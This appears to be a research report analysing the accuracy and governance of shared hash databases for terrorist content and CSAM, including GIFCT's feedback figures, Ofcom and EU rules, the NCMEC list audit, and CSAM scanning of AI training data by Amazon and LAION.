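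In its report for 2022, GIFCT also broke the database down by ideology. Only 0.05% of hashes had an ideology label, which would be about 1,200 hashes even at the database's present size. Of the labelled hashes, 96.56% were labelled as Islamist extremism, but with so few labelled, this is not strong evidence that the database as a whole is lopsided.

The small number of hashes matters less than how they were chosen. A random sample of 1,200 would be enough to estimate the true share to within about one percentage point, but there is no sign that these hashes were a random sample. The result could have been much the same if a single company had labelled one batch of Islamic State videos and nobody else had used the labels, so the figure describes very little beyond the labelled hashes.

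The attack labels are more useful here because they cover far more hashes. The Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attackers were all far-right, and their footage accounts for about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the database at the end of 2025. Islamist material can therefore make up at most about 93% of the hashes.

Content from groups on the UN list probably still makes up most of the database. In July 2021 those groups accounted for about 93% of the content, and the database held some 320,000 distinct items. If that percentage applies to distinct items and members have kept most of them, nearly 300,000 of today's 408,000 items come from listed groups and were already in the database then.

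### Did widening the criteria correct a bias?

GIFCT defends the changes mainly by arguing that the original list was biased. Many of the people Allison-Hope and colleagues consulted thought that the narrow scope reflected a wider habit in counterterrorism of concentrating on Islamist groups and neglecting white supremacists. The three manifestos are a clear example. Under the old rules, members could share the hash of a minor video from an al-Qaeda affiliate but not the hash of a document that had directly inspired a mass shooting.

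This is a good argument for adding far-right material. GIFCT could hardly have done so just by listing more groups, because many far-right attackers act alone or belong to loose online scenes. To cover their material, GIFCT needed a criterion based on what they produce.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the database as a whole. If the database wrongly includes an Arabic-language video, adding a neo-Nazi manifesto does not help the person who posted the video. Muslims may face too many wrongful removals while far-right content is overlooked, and broader criteria help only with the second problem. They may make the first worse, because reviewers have to use more judgment. The old entries also remain, so the new criteria can change the balance of the database only slowly.

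Critics of GIFCT who object to both state influence and vague categories would also have trouble accepting either the UN list or the behavioural criteria. Governments controlled the UN list, which was precise but left out most of the far right. The behavioural criteria can apply to any ideology, but companies decide what they mean.

### Open changes and quiet ones

*Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* is the best evidence against the charge that GIFCT expanded the database by stealth. In it, GIFCT published its reasons, the alternatives and the outside papers before adding the new categories. Outsiders had no vote, but they could see what GIFCT was doing and object. The 2019 change was less orderly, since the companies acted first and wrote the rule a month later. This is easy to excuse given how fast the Christchurch video was spreading, and the conditions they wrote were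 specific.

It is harder to rule out that members gradually applied a label like glorification to milder content while the wording of the criteria stayed the same. The published totals show no sign of a sudden expansion. The number of distinct items rose by about 28% between July 2021 and the end of 2025, and the mix of labels changed only moderately. But the totals don't show how severe the content is, since a celebration of a beheading and a sympathetic political speech would each count as one item of glorification. Checking whether members had become less strict would require comparing the original files with the criteria.

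The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarizes an October 2025 discussion among specialists. The Initiative is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Participants in the discussion warned of "scope creep", in which a system built for one purpose slowly takes on others with weaker justification. They thought it especially likely where countries define terrorism and violent extremism differently. They also feared that governments would seek access to the databases or turn them into tools of censorship by using loose legal definitions.

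The summary presents these as dangers and gives no example of a government having done this to GIFCT's database. One participant, however, argued that refusing to use such tools probably carries larger human rights risks, above all for children and potential victims of violence. That seems right for CSAM and footage of murders, but less obviously so for borderline material in a category like glorification, where each removal does less good and is more likely to suppress lawful speech.

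### From hashes to signals

The participants worried most that companies are starting to share "signals", a broader term that includes web addresses, usernames and other identifiers as well as hashes. Unlike a hash, which identifies a file regardless of who posted it, a username points to a person, and several platforms may become suspicious of that person at once. The Global Network Initiative summary lists mistaken identity and threats to privacy among the added risks. Some banks are also exploring ways to contribute signals about fraud and child exploitation, although many financial firms have less experience with human rights safeguards than technology companies do.

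In 2025, GIFCT held a series of meetings, many of them closed to outsiders, for investigators at its member companies. *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (Gilmour, 2026), GIFCT's account of the meetings, reports that the group concluded GIFCT should keep looking for suitable ways to share "non-hashed signal". The practical reason is that extremists spread their activity across several services. A recruiter may meet someone on a gaming platform and then move the conversation to a messaging app, so neither company sees the whole pattern. Hashes are of little help in such cases because there may be no known file to match.

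The group also discussed "hybrid harms", in which violent extremists take part in child abuse or other crimes. Closer cooperation between the teams that handle these problems makes sense, but it blurs the original limits of GIFCT's work. GIFCT's new confidentiality agreement already prepares for wider sharing, and its 2026 working group was also due to study how users move between services.

Gilmour promises "appropriate guardrails" and consultation with human rights specialists. GIFCT has not yet published anything about signals that is as detailed as its 2021 report on hashes, so outsiders cannot tell which identifiers members would share or for what purpose. GIFCT has always said that hash sharing involves no user data, an assurance it would have to drop or heavily qualify if members began sharing usernames.

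### Pressure from the law

GIFCT's members chose to share hashes, but laws increasingly push platforms towards matching uploads against them. The European Union adopted its regulation on terrorist content online in 2021 and has applied it since June 2022. National authorities can order a service to take down a specific item within one hour. If they find that a service is exposed to terrorist content, for instance because it received two final removal orders within a year, the service must also take its own protective measures.

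The regulation lets companies choose their own measures and bars authorities from requiring automated tools. It still encourages hash matching indirectly, because a company that has to show it is doing something will find matching against a ready-made list cheaper than hiring reviewers. EU law also covers less glorification than GIFCT's 2021 wording. It treats glorification as terrorist content only when the material advocates terrorist offences and so creates a danger that someone will commit one. A company that removed everything labelled as glorification in the shared database could easily remove more than the EU requires.

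In *Pushing platforms to go further* (June 2025), the UK regulator Ofcom explicitly proposed perceptual hash matching as one of its measures to stop terrorism content "at source". According to *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, the measure would apply to large services with a medium or high risk of terrorism content and to file-storage and file-sharing services of any size with a high risk.

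Parliament's 40-day period for objecting to the resulting code changes began on 16 November 2026. If neither House objects, the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they cannot be in force before 2027. The codes recommend measures that companies can take to meet their legal duties, so companies are expected but not strictly required to use hash matching. Ofcom also has the power to issue Technology Notices dealing with terrorism content. In its annual report on that power for 2025, Ofcom wrote that it was still preparing its advice on how accurate the technology would have to be.

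Supporters see a benefit in this pressure. An article from GIFCT's academic research network, GNET (2025), noted that some of the largest companies had been cutting their safety teams and suggested that Ofcom's guidance could make further cuts harder.

The measure may burden small services most. James Baker of the Open Rights Group predicted that many would have to install matching technology, block British users or ignore the fines. Baker (2026) described the measure as applying to all file-sharing platforms, whereas the 2025 proposal required only high-risk ones to use matching. Even under the 2025 proposal, a small high-risk service would need a list to match against, and GIFCT shares its list only with members who meet its criteria.

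None of these laws determines what goes into the shared database, so they do not explain why GIFCT widened its criteria. GIFCT lets members ignore a match, but these laws could discourage them from doing so, because a company has a strong reason to remove a listed video if it expects a regulator to ask why the video is still online. A vague label that does limited harm in a voluntary system could therefore do more harm under these laws.

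British regulators are also extending hash matching to other kinds of content. *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) records Ofcom's decision that May to recommend it for intimate images shared without consent. According to Murray, the minister responsible, Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

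## What audits, feedback and appeals show about errors

Regulators are pushing more platforms towards hash matching, but nobody has published a reliable error rate for the shared database. GIFCT has released two kinds of evidence about labelling errors: members' feedback on one another's entries, and a review in which some members checked their own. Most entries looked sound in both, but neither was a random check by outsiders. GIFCT also publishes no figures on matching errors or on how many innocent posts its members have removed.

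There is better evidence about other systems, including one of Meta's internal hash lists and an American list of CSAM hashes that an outside company has checked in full.

### The 2022 feedback figures

GIFCT added a feedback function to the database in 2019. A company that adds a hash is automatically the first to vouch for it, so GIFCT counts a hash as having feedback only when it also has a second opinion. GIFCT reported 34,014 such hashes for 2022, or 1.63% of the total, representing only about 9,000 distinct items. Members agreed that 94% of these hashes met the inclusion criteria and disputed the other 6%, or about 2,000 hashes.

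GIFCT then restated the 6% as approximately 0.097% of all hashes in the database. The arithmetic is right, but 0.097% is not an error rate, because it counts about 2.05 million hashes that had no second opinion as correct. A teacher who read 16 of 1,000 essays and failed one could report a 0.1% failure rate in the same way, without knowing how good the other 984 were.

GIFCT put the figure under the heading "False Positives", which makes it easy to misread. But one page earlier, it warned that feedback was not evenly spread across the database and that extrapolating from it was unsound.

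Because of that warning, the 6% also shouldn't be applied to the whole database, which would give about 125,000 wrong hashes. Members tend to leave feedback when a match on their own platform raises questions, so doubtful entries may be over-represented and 6% may be too high. But members see the content behind a hash only when a copy turns up on their service, so an obscure video listed by mistake could stay in the database for years without feedback.

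A dispute doesn't prove that an entry is wrong. GIFCT attributes many disputes to differences between companies' policies, so a member may only have meant that it would not remove the item itself. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from sister companies. Facebook and Instagram both had access to the database in 2022, as did Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn, and GIFCT does not say how many second opinions came from related companies like these.

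### The disputes that disappeared

The feedback figures changed oddly over the next year. The table combines GIFCT's reports for 2022, 2023 and 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes with a second opinion | 34,014 | about 45,000 | about 48,000 (calculated) |
| Share of all hashes | 1.63% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Of these, share where a member disputed that the item met the criteria | 6% | under 0.01% | not given |
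| Of these, share where a member disputed the category label | not given | 5% | not given |

In 2023, members objected to at most four of the 45,000 hashes being in the database. They disputed the category label for 5%, for example when one company had labelled a video as glorification and another thought it was recruitment.

Members may have removed the 2,000 or so hashes in dispute in 2022, or GIFCT may have sorted the same disputes differently, since 5% of 45,000 is about 2,250, which is close to the earlier number. If GIFCT did sort them differently, many of the disputes in 2022 were never about labelling errors, and the 6% was too high. GIFCT does not explain the change, and a figure that depends this much on how it sorts the answers is a poor guide to accuracy.

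Feedback also did not keep up with the database's growth. By the end of 2025, about 2.35 million hashes had no second opinion, roughly 300,000 more than in 2022.

### What members found in their own entries

In 2022 GIFCT also asked several members to review hashes they had added themselves. Each was to sample randomly from three groups: content from organisations on the UN list, footage of attacks, and hashes that another member had disputed. According to GIFCT, the members found no significant quality errors, but they did find a very small number of hashes with the wrong category label and even fewer that did not meet the inclusion criteria. They corrected or removed these.

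Random sampling was an improvement on voluntary feedback, but GIFCT did not publish how many members took part, how many hashes they checked or how many errors they found. Members were also reviewing their own earlier decisions. If a company's policy counts a certain kind of speech as terrorist content, its reviewers will probably reach the same conclusion the second time, so the exercise was a better test of consistency than of accuracy.

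Errors were only slightly more common among hashes with feedback from another member than among those without. GIFCT took this as support for its feedback tool, but it also undermines the 0.097% figure, which is based on the assumption that hashes without feedback contain no errors. Feedback may be a weak indicator of errors, or companies may have been reluctant to accept other members' criticism.

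The wrong entries were mostly hard cases. All the content that members removed after the sampling had some link to terrorist or violent extremist material but fell just outside the criteria. Sometimes a company's policy had changed since it added the hash, or extremists had started using the content differently.

One company made a worse mistake by listing a harmless music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. GIFCT does not say why the company listed it. The company removed the listing after another member questioned it, so the feedback tool can evidently work when members use it.

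For a small percentage of the sampled hashes, the company no longer had the original file, so nobody could check whether the entry was correct. These were probably older entries, since companies delete removed content after a set period. A review limited to surviving files will therefore tend to miss mistakes from the database's early years.

The number of removals doesn't measure the error rate. GIFCT writes of errors in "a few instances", but judging by its totals, members removed at least 290,000 hashes between July 2021 and late 2022. They added about that many for the attacks in Buffalo, Udaipur and Memphis alone, yet the total fell. Most of the removals probably had nothing to do with errors. The number of distinct items rose in the same period, so members may have been deleting redundant hashes of items that stayed on the list. Something similar seems to have happened later. The number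 of hashes with attack labels fell from roughly 414,000 at the end of 2023 to 303,000 at the end of 2025, even though members could by then share footage from six more attacks. GIFCT's report for 2025 does not explain the fall.

Outside reviewers could get a useful estimate of the error rate from a random sample of manageable size. If they checked 3,000 items and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%. Members have already given second opinions on three times that many items, but not on a random sample.

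### One cartoon and 215 appeals

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) gives the best account of what a single labelling error can do. The Board is an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground.

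Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon. A reviewer had mistakenly added the image to an internal hash list (which Meta calls a Media Matching Service bank) for content from criminal organisations. Nobody had reported the user's post, which had three views.

The software also removed other people's copies. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%). The appeals show how easily Meta could have identified the bad entry, but not how accurate the rest of the list was, since they all concerned the same picture. An automatic alert about the appeals went to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still on the list a month later, when the Oversight Board took up the case.

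Meta's other safeguards also failed. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image went on this list. The user appealed the removal and lost because a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that this decision was also wrong. Human review therefore only partly protects against bad entries, particularly when the reviewer already knows that the system has flagged the post.

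The cartoon's 98% appeal success rate was unusually high for Facebook. According to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020), Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of what it called terrorist propaganda in the first three months of that year. Users appealed 180,100 of these removals, and Facebook restored 22,900 pieces as a result, about 13% of those appealed.

Appeals still reveal only some of the errors. In the same three months, Facebook restored 199,200 pieces of content removed as terrorist propaganda without receiving an appeal, almost nine times as many as it restored on appeal. All these figures combine hash matching, classifiers and human decisions, so they do not give an error rate for any one method.

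Responding to the Board's recommendations in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry for another review after a few successful appeals. Meta refused to publish error rates for its lists by type of content, arguing that the figures could cause confusion because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. This argument is reasonable when a reviewer checks a match before Meta acts on it, but in the cartoon's case the later step was an appeal, which the user lost. The Board had also found that Meta was not measuring the accuracy of these lists for each policy.

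The cartoon is not an example of an error in the shared database. In a public comment on the case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2022) concluded that the list was probably Meta's own, but noted that it was unclear whether Meta kept GIFCT's hashes separately.

But a similar error in the shared database could be harder to spot. Meta received all 215 appeals and still failed to act on them. If the same appeals were spread evenly across the 23 members that GIFCT lists as using or connecting to the database, each company would receive about nine. The company that had added the hash would not learn of the other companies' appeals unless those companies left feedback. In 2021, Allison-Hope and colleagues proposed an automatic block on disputed hashes. It would work much like Meta's circuit breaker, but it would depend on members recording their disputes.

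### Lost evidence from wars

Wrongful removals can especially harm people who document wars, because their footage often looks like propaganda. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts, photographs and videos that its investigators had cited in reports since 2007 to support allegations of abuse. Of these, 619, or 11%, were gone.

The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war in Syria, runs a script each month to check whether the original posts are still online. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the share of its YouTube material that had disappeared rose from 13% to 20% in the first half of 2020. The Archive said the rate had "roughly doubled", but this is an increase of about half. The script also does not show why a video is gone, and some uploaders may have deleted their own videos, perhaps for safety.

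Restored videos are stronger evidence of error, because YouTube chose to put them back. By 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped to restore more than 650,000 videos, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The archive also helped Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently recover an account that YouTube had deleted. The group's activists recorded the crimes of the Islamic State and were among its best-known opponents.

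Classifiers probably caused much of this loss. YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos in June 2017. In *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, an essay from the Archive's parent organisation, Mnemonic, Kayyali (2022) recalls that Syrian material started disappearing very quickly as soon as YouTube announced the change. EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness explain in a joint publication that a company might train such a system on a large number of Islamic State videos. A classifier trained this way could easily misclassify an activist's film as propaganda, since both may show the same flags, streets and victims.

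YouTube also closed whole channels. The New Arab reported in 2017 that about 180 channels connected with Syria had been shut since June. The Syrian Archive recovered about 20 of them, containing some 400,000 videos, so the large totals of lost footage reflect a much smaller number of decisions. Closing a channel by mistake can remove a great deal of material at once, as a bad hash can, though the cause is different.

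Human reviewers made some of the mistakes, and YouTube relied on them less for a time because of the pandemic. In March 2020, it announced that its automated systems would remove some content without human review. That year, the Syrian Archive recorded a rise in the number of videos disappearing from YouTube.

Hash matching may have contributed to the loss of evidence, but it cannot recognise an activist's new video. It is more likely to catch Islamic State films that activists repost as evidence. In those cases the match is correct, and the mistake is removing the post. A classifier's error could also enter a hash list if a company wrongly removed a video and then added its hash. Outsiders cannot see which method removed a particular video, so they cannot tell how much evidence was lost through hash matching.

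These counts can't provide an error rate for the shared database, but they show the harm an error can do. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. Kayyali describes it as the court's first warrant based on social media content. If platforms had removed the videos before investigators saved them, the court might not have issued the warrant.

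### The audit of an American CSAM list

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has had its CSAM list checked far more thoroughly. It hired Concentrix, a content moderation company, to review all 325,885 videos and 213,037 images on the list. Two moderators separately judged whether each item met the US federal definition of child pornography (Concentrix, 2024).

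Concentrix found 59 exceptions among 538,922 items, or about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the legal definition, five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged videos, and in the other two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 from its list within five business days.

This is an excellent result, but the checks were quick. Nine moderators made more than a million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40% to 65% of their working time on them. Assuming eight-hour days, they spent about four to six seconds on each review. That may be enough to recognize unmistakable abuse, but it is very little time to estimate a teenager's age. NCMEC also supplied the review system and the protocols, although it did not intervene once the audit had started.

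The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already classified every item as CSAM, which may have influenced them. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) tested this kind of influence by having specialists from the Dutch National Police sort 2,031 images and videos into CSAM, animal pornography or "other". The specialists agreed on 89.4% of files when they could not see earlier classifications and on 97.1% when they could.

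Part of the difference may have come from the material, since the researchers used different items in the two rounds. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, also rose, from 0.67 to 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement). The earlier classifications may have helped the specialists notice something they would have missed, or the specialists may simply have followed their colleagues.

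The Dutch experiment does not show that 10% of a CSAM list is wrong, because a police specialist picked the test items to cover a range of ages and degrees of severity, and many of them did not belong on any list. The items on NCMEC's list had already passed NCMEC's own checks. Even if Concentrix had missed nine out of every ten errors on that list, the true error rate would be only about 0.1%.

CSAM organisations reach this level partly by checking entries before they share them. Rottier and colleagues describe five unnamed organisations that run hash databases. Two require three reviewers to agree. A third varies the number of reviews by case, and a fourth went from three reviewers to two after finding that the third added little. The fifth has no fixed verification process. It lets member organisations add hashes directly under shared criteria and relies on them to flag mistakes afterwards.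 This description closely matches GIFCT's public account of its own database.

A third reviewer can still be useful. In the part of the Dutch experiment where specialists could see earlier votes, at least one of the three disagreed in about 8% of cases. Rottier and colleagues therefore suggest two reviewers for clear cases and a third for doubtful ones. This would also spare staff from looking at abuse unnecessarily.

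The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline whose list had about 3.2 million hashes at the end of 2025, keeps checking and updating old entries. Its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos that year and added 317,101 to the list. The other 197,730 assessments were for quality control or to add detail to existing records. By comparison, GIFCT members had recorded second opinions on about 48,000 hashes in the six years since GIFCT introduced its feedback function.

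### Why terrorist content is harder to verify

Reviewers of CSAM need context too. In the Dutch study, specialists disagreed most often because one recognised an apparently neutral image as part of a known abuse series and another did not. Age was also difficult to judge, and captions sometimes changed how the specialists classified an image. The IWF's assessors use police intelligence to identify older teenagers whose age they cannot judge by sight.

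But these questions are mostly about what happened when someone made the picture, such as whether the person was a child and whether the picture is part of a record of abuse. The answers do not change later, and a reviewer with enough information can settle them. Countries also agree on the worst material. The IWF's list uses an international standard, Interpol's Baseline, for content that is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. There is no comparable standard for terrorist propaganda.

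A reviewer checking an entry in the shared database often has to know who made the content and what that group does. GIFCT reported in 2023 that when members disagreed about whether an item met the criteria, the dispute was most often over whether its producer was a terrorist or violent extremist entity. The picture alone may not show this, because a man giving a speech beside a flag could belong to an armed group, a political party or a militia that one government supports and another has banned. The reviewer may need to know the language, the region and the date.

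Whether an item belongs in the database can also change. An extremist group may adopt an old song as its anthem, or a company may list a clip because a movement is using it and later find that ordinary people have turned it into a joke. GIFCT lists changes in how extremists use content as one reason for removing hashes. An audit of such entries would go out of date faster than an audit of CSAM hashes.

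These difficulties affect some parts of the database more than others. In 2022 and 2023, members agreed with every attack-footage hash they gave feedback on. That feedback was voluntary, but the agreement makes sense because an attacker's recording of a murder is usually easy to identify. Glorification, the most common label, is much harder to judge.

GIFCT's lack of the original files is a bigger obstacle to a full audit than the size of its database. NCMEC has a legal right to keep the material on its list indefinitely, so its auditors could look at every item. GIFCT's database has fewer distinct items than Concentrix checked in eight weeks, though reviewers would need longer for each one and would have to know many more languages.

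Even with all the files, auditors could measure only some of the errors. CSAM is illegal to share almost regardless of who posts it or why, so confirming that an entry is CSAM nearly always confirms that platforms should remove every copy. But auditors could confirm that an Islamic State execution video belonged in the database and still not know whether a particular copy came from a recruiter or from a lawyer collecting evidence against the killers. To find out how often platforms wrongly remove such copies, auditors would also have to examine a sample of the posts that members removed.

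## What happened when hash lists were run on AI training data

Several AI developers check their training data against lists of known CSAM, and detailed figures are available for two cases. In 2025 Amazon used loose matching, and more than 99% of the items it flagged turned out not to be CSAM. In 2024 LAION used exact hashes to check its public image dataset, LAION-5B, and removed 2,236 links out of 5.8 billion. No developer appears to have published a similar test with terrorist content. Language models are also trained mainly on text, which the shared database barely covers.

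### Amazon's 1.1 million matches

In an account of its work against CSAM in 2025, Amazon says its software compared billions of publicly available items with hashes of known CSAM and flagged 1,098,047 images and videos. Amazon removed all of them before training its models and reported them to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's channel for reports of suspected child exploitation. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and the other 99.60% were false positives.

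Amazon deliberately chose a loose match threshold, which catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, a spokesperson called the threshold "over-inclusive" and said the company would rather report too much than miss something. Amazon has not published the threshold, the type of hash or the name of the list. Its explanation suggests that nearly all the false positives were matching errors. Labelling errors are also an unlikely cause if Amazon used NCMEC's list or a similar one, because the audit of NCMEC's list found about one bad entry in 9,000.

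The loose threshold did little harm to the training data. If Amazon scanned two billion items, it discarded about one in 1,800, far fewer than ordinary quality filters remove. The harm came from sending every match to NCMEC without checking it.

### The complaint about the reports

Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC about 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The reports contained neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC's staff could not check a match. The reports also omitted where Amazon had found the file.

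NCMEC told the US Senate that law enforcement could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC quotes an Amazon representative as saying the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024. In a statement printed in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, it said that the data came from third parties and that a separate reporting channel kept these reports from diluting its others. This is a partial defence. A picture scraped from the web has no account holder the company can identify, so some of the usual details do not exist. But the picture did come from a web address, which NCMEC could have used to ask the host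 to remove it. Amazon said in January 2026 that it lacked the data for an actionable report. By April, Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to the committee's chairman that it had found addresses for confirmed items "where available" and passed them on.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. By then the public had also mistaken Amazon's reports for reports of AI-generated images. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked because it had found the material in AI training data. In July 2025 the New York Times took the resulting totals as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Amazon's reports made up at least 78% of the AI-related reports NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and none of them concerned an AI-generated image.

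Amazon withdrew the 1,093,671 false reports and added further filters. By August 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon staff were confirming matches before reporting them, and the reports included files and source addresses. Amazon could probably have done this from the start. Nine moderators auditing NCMEC's list made about as many judgments in eight weeks as this would have required, and Amazon's photo storage service already had people verify its matches.

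Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan training data and have reported possible CSAM. Meta said that it scans but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said that it scans and has had nothing to report. By NCMEC's count, companies other than Amazon made just over 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data in 2025. These companies have not said how many items they scanned. Their numbers may be lower than Amazon's because of stricter thresholds, cleaner sources or fewer pictures.

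### Why almost every flag was wrong

Amazon's filter had a low false positive rate, but its precision was poor, mainly because CSAM is extremely rare in a general collection of web pictures.

Precision depends on the false positive rate (f) and two other quantities. Prevalence (p) is the share of scanned items that really are CSAM. The detection rate (d) is the share of that CSAM which the filter flags. Correct flags then make up p × d of everything scanned, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × f, so:

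precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Amazon has published how many of its flags were correct and how many were wrong, but not exactly how many items it scanned or how much CSAM it missed. The table assumes a detection rate of 90% and two billion items, the smallest whole number that fits "billions".

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 4,862 | 4,376 | 486 |
| Innocent items | about 1,999,995,000 | 1,093,671 | about 1,998,901,000 |

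On these assumptions, the false positive rate is 1,093,671 divided by about two billion, or 0.055%. In every million items, the filter correctly flagged about 2.2 and wrongly flagged about 547. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was therefore 2.2 divided by 549, or 0.4%.

The assumptions do not affect the precision, which comes from Amazon's counts. If Amazon scanned ten billion items, the false positive rate was only 0.011%, but there were still 250 wrong flags for every correct one. To make half its flags correct without losing any of the CSAM it found, Amazon would have needed a false positive rate 250 times lower.

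A long list makes false matches more likely, because each picture could match any entry by chance. NCMEC shared its list of 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. If Amazon used a list of that length, its software made about 24 quadrillion comparisons, and roughly one in 22 billion produced a false match.

If the same filter were run on a collection with a higher proportion of CSAM, a much larger share of the images it flagged would be CSAM. One example is NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the set contained abuse images, and 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported that more than 120 of them showed known victims. That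 is about 170 per million, some 70 times the prevalence assumed for Amazon's data. The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and the false positive rate at 0.055%, and changes only the prevalence.

| Listed items per million scanned | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2.4 (Amazon, as assumed above) | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 170 (NudeNet) | 22% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

This arithmetic applies to any rare material and any kind of filter, including an extremism classifier. A developer can improve precision by scanning the riskiest sources first, as researchers did with LAION-5B.

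### Searching LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl. The dataset contains captions and links for 5.8 billion pictures, but users have to download the pictures themselves. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the dataset.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with a classifier and keywords. In December 2023 Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that hundreds of known abuse images had got through. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the search to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Microsoft's online PhotoDNA service accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking every link would have taken some 37 years. The team had to choose where to look:

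1. They started with pictures that LAION's own classifier had rated as most likely to be unsafe. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the pictures so that the researchers did not have to download them.
2. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), who are allowed to view such material, looked at the matches and set aside any mistakes.
3. The team then searched for pictures similar in content to the confirmed ones, using numerical descriptions already in the dataset. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
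4. They ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, on pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
5. They compared the exact fingerprints in the dataset with cryptographic hashes from NCMEC.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. The rest were not necessarily false positives, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked and nobody could view those pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that the true total was probably at least 30% higher than the team's count, and guessed that it might be two to five times as high.

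Amazon's scan and Thiel's search produced different kinds of figures because Amazon checked everything with one loose test, while Thiel combined several methods on a small, suspicious part of the dataset. Thiel's approach made the matches more reliable but left most of the dataset unexamined.

### Cleaning LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset the day before Stanford published the report. Removing the bad links and publishing a new version would have let anyone obtain a directory of abuse images by comparing the two versions.

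In 2023 LAION computed exact hashes of the pictures so that users could tell if somebody had tampered with them. It later compared these hashes with those from C3P, the IWF and Thiel, and some links matched more than one list (LAION, 2024).

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
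| All sources, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The hotlines' 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches. At least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from the much shorter list that Thiel had compiled while searching this dataset. Some of these pictures may have been new. Others were probably resized or recompressed copies of files on the hotlines' lists, which PhotoDNA could recognise but an exact hash could not.

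Exact hashes made matching errors very unlikely, but LAION removed the links without opening them and could not tell how many still worked. It therefore calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected CSAM. This is a fair bound for exact copies of files on the lists LAION used, but it is unjustified as a limit on all the CSAM in the dataset, because altered copies and images not on the lists would not have matched.

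For the research version of the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, LAION then removed every picture that its classifier scored above 0.95 for being unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This removed 65 million entries, about 29,000 for every link the hash lists had identified. For a stricter version, LAION removed 176 million entries, including most of the pornography.

LAION chose the 0.95 cut-off because the great majority of the CSAM matches had scored above 0.99. Thiel's team began its search with the pictures that the same classifier had scored highest, which may partly explain this pattern. LAION's log records 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95.

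LAION could publish the new version without identifying the few thousand suspect links because it also removed tens of millions of harmless ones. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new version. LAION concluded that classifiers and keyword filters were not reliable enough alone, and recommended that other dataset builders obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

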